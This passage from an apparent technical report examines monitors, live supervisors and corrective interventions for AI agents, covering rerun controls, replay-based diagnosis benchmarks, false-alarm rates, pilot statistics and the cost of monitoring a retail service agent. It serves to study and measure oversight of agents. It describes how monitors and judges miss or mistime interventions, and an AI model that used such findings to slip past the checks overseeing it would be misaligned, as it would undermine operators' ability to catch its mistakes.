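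In the same study, three plain reruns repaired 6.9% of 536 failed runs, while the same number of attempts repaired 3.7% with a critic's advice and 4.3% with the agents' own reflection. Without the reruns for comparison, the critic's result might have looked like a small success.

If nothing else changes between two runs, chance turns as many failures into successes as successes into failures, on average. These changes cancel out in the net result, but they still count towards both r, the share of failures that become successes, and d, the share of successes that become failures. If the "correction" is only a fresh run, p · r equals (1 - p) · d on average, where p is the agent's failure rate, and the threshold d / (r + d) equals p. Rates measured without a control therefore pull the threshold towards the failure rate of the tested agent, which makes them a poor guide for an agent with a different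 failure rate.

Vasudev and colleagues had no control of this kind, but their ceilings provide a rough substitute. Qwen got 43% of the HotPotQA questions wrong. A second run with no correction would have gained 11.0 points, recovering 26% of those questions, though an appendix gives the gain as only 5.3 points, or 12%. Rollback recovered 18%. For GLM-4.7, the same calculation gives 19% to 23% for a second run and 16% for rollback. The rollbacks may well have helped only by giving the agent another chance.

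A full rerun is an imperfect control because the agent also makes the decisions before the mistake again, and it may never reach the same situation. It is better to compare two copies of the run from the moment of the alarm, as Ji and colleagues did for Sentry.

Luan and colleagues built a tool that makes such comparisons possible for complicated systems. It records every model response and tool result, replays them up to the chosen point, and then lets the agents continue live. The original failure recurred in 80.8% of these replays, compared with 68.0% of full reruns. The remaining variation arose after the chosen point, for example when a website rejected a request that it had accepted in the original run.

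### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes the control in its score. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps much like the one in the kettle case, such as an outdated policy stored next to the current one.

After a failed run, another model reads the complete record and names one step and one action to replace it. The software restores the back office to the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue by itself. It does this five times. It also replays the agent's original action at the same step five times:

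score = (successes after the new action - successes after the original action) / 5

The diagnosing model can't send the agent advice, so a high score requires an action that changes the course of the run. The researchers used 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably. In each case, the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most one time in five when continued from its first irreversible action.

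The average scores of 13 diagnosing models ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the differences between them was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

In one run, the agent had calculated all the refunds for late deliveries correctly but sent the customer an incomplete e-mail. Nine models replaced the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a correct refund from 2.66 euros to 12.26 euros. None of the five continuations succeeded after that change, compared with three of five after the original action, so the correction harmed a run that was quite likely to recover without it.

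Canale and Soulis then tested five models as live supervisors on the same 62 failures, mixed with 25 successful runs. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and had no information about how the run would end. The net score in the last column covers all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

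| Model | Failing runs, diagnosed afterwards | Failing runs, supervised live | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosis but the weakest at supervision. It scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when diagnosing afterwards (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference, so the gap may be specific to this model.

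A model that reviews a failed run afterwards has a record of the outcome and every consequence of the mistake, so it only has to find a point where one different action would have changed the outcome. A live supervisor has to decide, at about 17 points in an average run, whether to use its only intervention now or save it for an action the agent hasn't taken yet.

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to use its intervention too early. In 40% of the failing runs, it acted before the step it named when it diagnosed the same run afterwards. In 81% of its interventions in failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Such an intervention leaves the later decision to the agent. If a supervisor makes the retail agent open the current returns page at the start, the agent may still forget the deduction when it issues the refund,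 and the supervisor can no longer step in. Replacing the 60 euros with 40 just before the payment would have corrected the refund.

GPT-6.1 Sol may also have trailed the two leading supervisors partly because it reasoned less. It wrote about 1,000 tokens at each decision, while they wrote about 5,900 and 8,700. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had another possible advantage: 41 of the 62 failures came from the same model running without extended reasoning, so in those cases it was in a sense reviewing its own work with more reasoning.

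False alarms did almost no damage in these tests. The five supervisors intervened 17 times in good runs, and the average effect on such runs was between 0 and 0.8 points. Usually, the supervisor sent a different refund or e-mail and the agent still finished the task correctly. However, the tests included only good runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when restarted, so these runs were hard to spoil. Failing runs also made up 71% of the total, far more than in ordinary service. If one run in ten failed, Gemini's 45.5-point gain on failing runs would raise overall success by only about 4.6 points, before subtracting any harm from interruptions.

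### Why other studies report gains

Vasudev and colleagues tested close to the weakest possible form of correction. Their warning contained no information about the mistake, and their critic was small and trained on only 158 tasks. They also tried a longer message, which raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. In its template, they still asked the agent only to think again and try another approach, so the test provides little evidence about how well specific diagnoses work.

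Corrections based on a specific diagnosis have worked better. Luan and colleagues' method looks for four symptoms during a run: a broken instruction, repetition without progress, an unresolved technical problem, and a mismatch between plan and action. When it finds one, it rewinds the run to that point and gives an instruction that fits the symptom. A single intervention of this kind repaired 20.1% of the 536 failures, compared with 3.7% for interventions at random points without a diagnosis. The experiment changed both the timing and the instruction, so the gain could come from either or both.

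Sentry and LivePlan, which also give specific advice, recovered more runs than they disrupted. Their tests included runs that could get worse, so the results are better evidence than a recovery rate alone.

Many of the encouraging results come only from failed runs, so they can't show whether correction disrupts runs that would have succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step of a failed run and keeps the repair if the rerun succeeds. This is a good way to find out what went wrong, but during a live run nobody knows yet that it will fail, and the system can't try several repairs on a real customer. Nanda and colleagues' recovery rate for Wink likewise covers only runs in which Wink had found a fault.

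A high failure rate also makes a correction look safer than it would be where fewer runs fail. In Luan and colleagues' web tasks, 536 of 600 runs failed. Their method rescued 108 of them, so it would have increased the number of successes even if it had spoiled all 64 runs that succeeded without it. If only one run in ten failed, the same recovery rate would raise the success rate by two percentage points, and spoiling 2.2% of the successful runs would cancel that gain.

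### Running a pilot

Before switching on a correction, the retailer can test it in four steps:

1. Let the alarm run silently on ordinary cases and record what it would have flagged. Once the outcomes are known, this gives the failure rate, the share of failures caught and the false-alarm rate, at no risk to customers.
2. In a test copy of the shop's systems, restore each flagged run to the moment of the alarm. Continue it several times with the correction and equally often without it. Include the good runs that the alarm flagged by mistake.
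3. Check whether each continuation completed the task and left no unwanted changes. A fault that has disappeared isn't enough.
4. Count the recoveries and disruptions, subtract those in the uncorrected copies, and calculate the net change for the failure rate in ordinary service.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to discover a collapse like MiniMax's but usually too few to confirm a small gain. If the retail agent fails one task in ten, 50 tasks contain about five failures. Suppose the correction rescues two of them and spoils none of the 45 good runs. The recovery rate is 40%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 77%, and the disruption rate could be as high as 7.9%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples and which Luan and colleagues also use.) If both rates were at the favourable ends of their intervals,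 success would rise by 7.7 percentage points. If both were at the unfavourable ends, it would fall by 5.9 points.

McNemar's test leads to the same warning more simply. It uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ between the two conditions, and checks whether they could plausibly have split as they did if recoveries and disruptions were equally likely. Two recoveries and no disruptions are not significant. Without disruptions, it takes at least six recoveries to reach the usual 5% level. At a recovery rate of 40%, the retailer would need about 150 cases to expect six.

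The ALFWorld pilot's result is uncertain for the same reason. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), in which rollback recovered 16 of 134 failures and disrupted 9 of 16 successes. With so few successes, the disruption rate could be anywhere from 33% to 77%. Combined with the range for the recovery rate, this puts the threshold between 64% and 91%, a range that includes the agent's failure rate of 89%. McNemar's test on the 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions gives a p-value of 0.23, which slightly overstates the evidence because three runs of the same task are not independent.

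The retailer can use its cases more efficiently by collecting failures and successes separately. If correction recovered 40 of 100 old failures, the interval for the recovery rate would be 31% to 50%. The sample of good runs needs to be larger because, when 10% of runs fail, a one-point rise in the disruption rate lowers overall success nine times as much as a one-point rise in the recovery rate raises it. If correction disrupted none of 100 good runs, the true disruption rate could still be 3.7%, which would lower overall success by 3.3 points and could cancel the gain from recoveries. If it disrupted none of 300, the upper limit would be 1.3%, and the possible loss would be 1.1 points, compared with a gain of at least 3.1 points from recoveries.

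Old failures still need to be compared with the uncorrected copies from the second step, because some may succeed on a rerun by luck. The pilot's rates apply only to the agent, correction and kind of task tested. Vasudev and colleagues did not check whether such rates hold for other tasks and consider it unlikely, so the retailer should repeat the pilot when it changes the agent's model or gives the agent a new kind of case.

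## What does correction cost to run?

A correction that passes its pilot also has to be worth its price. Part of the price falls on every run, because a monitor reads the runs that go well too. The rest falls on flagged runs: the intervention, the extra steps the agent takes afterwards, the customer's wait, and the time of any employee who looks at the alarm. Some corrected runs end sooner, which saves money. All of this fits into one ratio:

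cost per additional success = (monitoring + interventions + extra steps + delay + human time - savings) / (runs rescued - runs spoiled)

If a correction spoils as many runs as it rescues, it isn't worth running, however little it costs. Delay can be included in the total cost only if the operator can put a monetary value on waiting, so it is often clearer to report it separately.

### The bill for 1,000 cases

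Suppose the retailer's agent handles 1,000 cases of 15 steps each and fails in 100 of them. Every model call costs 1 cent, whether the agent or a judge makes it, so the agent alone costs 150 euros. Each alarm triggers a rollback with a hint, which takes three more calls, rescues 45% of the failing runs and spoils 5% of the good runs it interrupts. The three calls and the 45% are close to the results of Dubey's best repair, while the 5% and the prices are invented. The alarm rates were measured for each trigger. The last column assumes that an employee who costs 30 euros an hour also spends two minutes on every alarm.

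| Trigger | Alarms | Additional successes | Computing cost | Cost per additional success | The same with an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in code | 93 | 42 | €2.79 | €0.07 | €2.29 |
| Statistical monitor | 207 | 17 | €6.21 | €0.37 | €12.81 |
| Monitor, then judge | 38 | 13 | €3.21 | €0.25 | €3.15 |
| Judge, once per run | 102 | 22 | €13.06 | €0.58 | €5.14 |
| Judge, after every step | 102 | 22 | €153.06 | €6.83 | €11.39 |

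Judging every step doubles the retailer's computing bill. The last row also makes this method look better than it is, because it assumes that judging a run 15 times raises no more false alarms than judging it once. If the judge's mistakes were independent from step to step, the judge would flag 55% of the good runs.

The setup with the lowest cost per success isn't always the best choice. Suppose each success is worth 20 euros, the amount of the kettle overpayment. Putting the judge behind the monitor saves 3 euros of computing but loses three or four successes, worth about 70 euros. If an employee has to look at every alarm, though, the judge also saves 169 euros of staff time, which makes the combination the better choice.

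### Cheap monitors and expensive ones

The monitor costs almost nothing to run. Dubey measured about 0.2 milliseconds to score a step and a median of 0.67 milliseconds to collect the measurements, so all 15,000 steps would take about 13 seconds of computing. Collecting the healthy runs needed after each change of model probably costs far more.

Dubey simulated calling the judge only in doubtful cases, using the real judge's error rates. Compared with judging every step, this took 6% of the calls and caught 43% as many failures, or about seven times as many per call.

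With the better judge that Dubey had first assumed, 8% of the calls kept 82% of the detections. A likely reason for the difference is that a mediocre judge benefits a lot from repeated checks, which it loses when it is called rarely. If it catches 55% of failures in one check and its mistakes are independent, it catches 80% in two. An operator who wants to save money this way should first measure the judge's accuracy on a single check.

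Sampling also lowers the cost. To track how common each fault was at Meta, Nanda and colleagues ran their classifiers on only a tenth of the daily traffic, about 8,000 trajectories. That is plenty for measuring a rate, but sampling can't correct the runs it leaves out.

### Model calls per recovered run

In Dubey's repair experiment, a plain rerun from the checkpoint used 14.7 model calls for each run it recovered. Naming the failed check used 6.4, and a general instruction to check again used 5.8. The general instruction looks cheapest, but it also recovered fewer runs. For 100 flagged runs, it would recover 36 with about 209 calls, while the named check would recover 45 with about 288. The nine further recoveries would cost about nine calls each, which is a bargain if a call costs a cent and a failed refund costs 20 euros. (The difference in recoveries between these two hints could be due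 to chance.)

Recovery takes more model calls when the agent has to repair a database. Dokme and colleagues divided all the calls a model made, including those in failed attempts, by its number of complete recoveries. The figures in the table are for 37 errors with a known fix, where every model had a repair plan.

| Model | Median calls per attempt | Calls per complete recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 12 | 21 |
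| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 415 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-6.1-sol each made a little over 400 calls in total, but GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 recoveries and Llama-3.3-70B only one. The figures of 391 and 415 calls per recovery are each based on a single recovery, so another round of tests could easily change them. Three other models completed no recoveries, so their ratio is undefined.

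The compute used in a single attempt can be misleading, because an agent that fails to notice its mistake stops early and uses little. In AppWorld, open-weight models without help made a median of two calls after the error and read 15,000 tokens, compared with five calls and 53,000 tokens when they had a repair plan.

These experiments also give an idea of what a pilot might cost. In one part of the study, three commercial models continued 648 conversations after an error, which cost $39.22. The language model that played the customer cost another $39.73, so a retailer that tests its correction on simulated customers could spend about half of its computing budget on simulating them.

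### The price of an additional bug fix

Liu and colleagues report costs in dollars, so the cost per additional fix can be calculated for LivePlan and for the two simpler kinds of advice they tested on SWE-bench Pro. Across both benchmarks, LivePlan cost an average of 8 cents more per task and raised the share of fixed bugs by 9.9 percentage points, or about 80 cents per additional fix. The results varied widely between the agents' models.

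| Agent's model | Cost per task, alone → with LivePlan | Per additional fix: LivePlan | Per additional fix: advice every five steps | Per additional fix: ready-made messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.05 → $0.15 | $0.81 | $1.00 | $1.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.78 → $1.04 | $1.71 | $0.46 | $3.47 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $0.24 → $0.24 | under $0.20 | $3.92 | slightly cheaper than no advice |

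For Gemini, regular advice was better value. LivePlan fixed 2.3 percentage points more bugs than regular advice but cost 20 cents more per task, or nearly $9 per additional fix. All of these costs per additional fix are probably too low, because some of the additional fixes were due to luck. Counting only tasks with stable outcomes would raise LivePlan's cost per additional fix by about two thirds.

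The advisor itself cost only 1 to 6 cents per task. With DeepSeek-V3, most of the added cost came from the agent's own work, because its average run grew from 16 steps to 30. Without LivePlan, it had often submitted unvalidated patches. On the easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 fixed more bugs with LivePlan, but its runs shrank from 70 steps to 58 and the cost per task, including the advisor, fell from 30 cents to 25.

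Fewer steps don't guarantee a lower cost. Gemini's runs on SWE-bench Pro fell from 75 steps to 47, yet the agent's own cost rose from 78 to 98 cents per task. This may be because LivePlan rejects some actions before the harness carries them out. The model call that proposed a rejected action still costs money, but the action may not count as a step.

The savings reported for Wink should also be read with caution. In the live comparison by Nanda and colleagues, sessions with Wink used 5.3% fewer tokens. Execution time fell by 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The paper doesn't state whether the token figure includes what the observer reads. In one of the team's experiments, the observer read the trajectory every five steps. The agent rereads it at every step, so an observer on that schedule would read about a fifth as much as the agent. If the token figure excludes this reading, Wink probably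 increased total token use. It could still save money overall, because developers had to step in less often and their time costs far more than tokens.

### Waiting for the observer

A blocking observer makes the agent wait for a verdict before it acts. The total delay is the number of checks times the length of each, so an observer that takes two seconds and checks every step adds 30 seconds to a 15-step run. A parallel observer like Wink adds no delay, but its advice can come too late. If the observer takes ten seconds and the agent acts every two, the agent takes five more steps before the advice arrives and may already have issued the refund.

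LivePlan makes the agent wait, but most of the waits are short. Its rules take a few milliseconds per step, and the agent waits for a language model only when the harness consults the advisor. The advisor's average delay was between 6 and 40 seconds, depending on the models and the benchmark. That is acceptable for a bug fix that runs for dozens of steps, but a customer in a chat window would notice it.

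Checking at fixed intervals also adds delay. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which an advisor checked DeepSeek-V3's work every five steps. At step 10 the agent opened the file with the bug, but the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the right place and told it to keep exploring. The advisor suggested a patch after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to end the run, and the bug stayed unfixed.

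The retailer could combine the two designs. The observer would run in parallel while the agent searches help pages, since a wrong search does no lasting harm. The harness would wait for the observer's verdict only before the agent issues a refund or sends an e-mail. The customer would then wait for one verdict instead of 15.

Some corrections also take up the user's time. Nanda and colleagues noticed that Wink's guidance could lead the agent to stop and ask the developer a question. Dokme and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-sol needed a median of 15 calls for a complete recovery in customer conversations when its plan told it to ask the user first, compared with 11 when it had no plan and usually didn't ask.

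### When to stop correcting

Every intervention adds to the cost of a run, and repeated ones can make the agent worse, so most systems set limits. LivePlan limits how often it may consult its advisor or reject an action, and the researchers also capped spending at $2 per task. When rules triggered its interventions, LivePlan intervened an average of 3.0 times per Gemini run and 1.5 times per MiniMax run. An advisor called every five steps intervened an average of 7.4 times per run with either model.

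*AgentTether* sends a reminder about a missing action only after at least five steps and five tool calls, repeats it at most once, and sends at most three such reminders per attempt. The reminders stop once the agent has completed all the required corrective actions. Yet in the three repairs that the reminders spoiled, the agent received 29 of them on average. More of these than usual were warnings about actions that change data, which the limit of three doesn't cover. An operator should therefore set a single limit on all kinds of intervention.

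The number of attempts needs a limit too. *AgentTether* allows three, but most of its successes on the Banking tasks came on the first attempt (36 of 49 for Qwen3.7-max and 47 of 56 for GPT-5.4). For Qwen3.7-max, the second and third attempts together repaired 13 of the remaining 47 tasks, or roughly 15% per attempt. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds its cost, including the cost of undoing the previous attempt. If a success is worth 20 euros, an attempt with a 15% chance of success would be worth up to 3 euros.

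The best correction for a stuck run may be to end it. Dubey's circuit breaker, which stops looping runs, saved 20 steps each time. If ten of the retailer's 100 failing runs were loops like these, stopping them would save 200 calls, or 2 euros. That would pay for most of the repairs triggered by the coded checks. Dubey's system also hands the case over without retrying when a tool returns a result in an impossible form.

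### Other ways to spend the money

Instead of correcting an agent's decisions, an operator could buy a stronger model, pay for more attempts or train the existing model. None of these studies compared correction with these alternatives on the same budget, but their figures allow rough comparisons.

Switching to a stronger model can be a better use of money than adding correction. On SWE-bench Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 without correction fixed more bugs than either of the other two models did with LivePlan, at 24 cents per task. An operator who switched from DeepSeek-V3 to MiniMax-M2.5 would pay about 62 cents per additional fix, compared with 81 cents for adding LivePlan to DeepSeek-V3, and would gain more than twice as many fixes. An operator using Gemini would save money by switching. Either operator could then add LivePlan to MiniMax-M2.5 at almost no extra cost. This comparison uses results from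 Liu and colleagues, whose study was not designed to make it. MiniMax-M2.5 specialises in coding and agent tasks, so its advantage may not carry over to customer service.

When repairing errors, the number of calls a model needs matters more than the price of each call. GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per recovery and gpt-oss-120b used 84, so a recovery would cost the same with either model if each GPT-6.1-sol call cost four times as much.

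The Banking tasks give the closest comparison for repeated attempts, because every method could make up to three attempts and stopped as soon as one succeeded. The figures cover the 83 tasks that Qwen3.7-max initially failed.

| What the agent received | Turns per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task | Tokens per repaired task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 1.99 million | 21.4 | 7.5 million |
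| Its own reflection | 82 | 1.97 million | 19.4 | 7.4 million |
| AgentTether's instructions | 77 | 1.67 million | 17.9 | 3.6 million |
| Instructions and reminders | 73 | 1.74 million | 20.9 | 2.9 million |

AgentTether repaired more tasks than plain reruns and used fewer tokens, partly because an early success makes the remaining attempts unnecessary. Across all three parts of the benchmark, *AgentTether* reports 56 turns, 1.20 million tokens and 15.6 minutes per failed task with full guidance, compared with 67 turns, 1.38 million tokens and 16.3 minutes for plain reruns. The token counts include those used by the models that diagnose failures and check the agent's behaviour. The reminders increased running time more than token use. On Banking they added three minutes per task, or about 25 minutes for each additional repair.

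Plain reruns look better when a run is cheap and its result is easy to check. DeepSeek-V3 costs 5 cents to run on each bug, and about 40 of its outcomes changed in a second run. If an operator could always recognise the better of two patches, the second run would fix about 20 more bugs, at roughly 65 cents for each additional fix, compared with LivePlan's 81 cents. In practice, the operator would sometimes choose the wrong patch.

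Training has a high fixed cost and adds little to the cost of each case afterwards, so it depends on volume. It pays for itself after

number of cases = cost of training / cost of correction per case

At 30 euros an hour, 500 diagnoses as slow as those in the AgentRx study would cost 5,000 euros before any training. Suppose this bought the retailer a model that did as well without correction as the old one did with it. The retailer would recover the money after about 1.8 million cases if the old model's correction used coded checks alone, about 52,000 if an employee looked at every alarm, and about 33,000 if a judge ran after every step. The real numbers would be higher, because the new model would still need some monitoring.
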